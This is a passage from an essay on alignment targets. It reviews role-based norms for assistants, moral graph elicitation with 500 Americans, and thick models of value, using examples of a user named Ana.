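But many roles require a judgement about what is good for the person. A good assistant does what Ana asks, within limits, and also notices when she is about to do something she will regret. To notice that, it needs some idea of what matters to her, so describing its role still requires an account of her values. Negotiating the norms is also difficult. When people disagree about what an assistant may do, they need some way to reach agreement, and if they vote or bargain, their preferences will affect the norms after all. Zhi-Xuan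 and colleagues don't claim to have settled this, and describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda. Their proposal seems strongest as a set of limits on what a system may do, whatever its user wants.

### Asking people what they pay attention to

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024) that values are attentional policies. Drawing partly on Charles Taylor, they held that a person's values consist of what she attends to when making choices that are meaningful to her, provided she sees attending to those things as part of living well and not only as a means to something else. Suppose Ana says she values friendship. When she helps friends, she may look for moments when they are too proud to ask for help, or for ways to make a dull job fun. These descriptions are more informative than "friendship",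 which nearly everyone approves of.

Their procedure, called moral graph elicitation, collects such policies in three steps.

1. A language model shows a person a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, and interviews her about how it should respond. It asks about her experience until it can describe what she would attend to, and puts this on a short "values card".
2. Participants consider pairs of cards and say whether a person who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser about that kind of situation.
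3. Their answers become arrows in a network. A value that many people regard as wiser than others rises to the top for that situation.

They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, one from a user seeking advice about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt that the process had represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final network was fair, even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had identified them as experts.

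The study suggests that people who disagree about abortion may agree more about what a good adviser should attend to. The approval figures are weaker evidence that the cards were accurate, because a language model led each conversation before writing the card, and people can be easy to lead. Some have defended moral opinions that experimenters had secretly reversed. A better test would check whether the cards predict what participants do months later, or whether a different interviewer would produce the same cards. Judgements of wisdom may also follow fashion, in which case the network would record what most people currently admire.

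Edelman and colleagues treat attentional policies as one example of a broader approach they call thick models of value. They contrast it with preference models and with "values as text", in which developers write principles in ordinary language and rely on an AI system to interpret them. Written principles can contain slogans as well as reasons, and a moderation system that follows a rule against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming one.

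A thick model would separate values such as love or responsibility from passing tastes and addictions, represent shared norms, and record how one value supports another, so that a system could apply them in new situations. In one example from *Full-Stack Alignment*, someone asks an assistant about health, and the assistant works out that she is hoping for vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

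These aims match several of the requirements at the start of this section, but Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman are also among the paper's lead authors, so their earlier study isn't independent support for it.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to recognise values that most people would accept as legitimate, and compare their approach to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without telling them what to say. But a grammar doesn't exclude a sentence because most people think it isn't worth saying. Suppose a man devotes his life to collecting traffic cones, with love, pride and a clear conscience. A model that classified this as a fad would wrongly exclude something he values, but one that included anything people sincerely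 described as valuable might also include values created by a clever advertising campaign. Preference models avoid this decision, but they count addictions as a result. Building a thick model requires the decision, which sacrifices some of the neutrality that made preferences attractive.

### Choosing a target

Valuing in Scheffler's or Tiberius's sense seems the best target for a theory of what human values are. It separates what Ana cares about from what merely moves her, and it includes reasons she could apply to situations new to her. It is somewhat harder to measure, though, and the log is more useful for predicting whether she will open the app tonight.

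It also doesn't determine what Ana should do when two things she values conflict. She values both her friendship and her health, and to choose between a day of lifting and a day of rest she needs to rank them. She may not have a ranking until the question comes up, and if an assistant works one out from her past behaviour, it may be making the decision for her. The assistant usually doesn't need to do this. After reading "Clear my Saturday", it can point out that she promised to help with a move and ask whether she meant to cancel that too.
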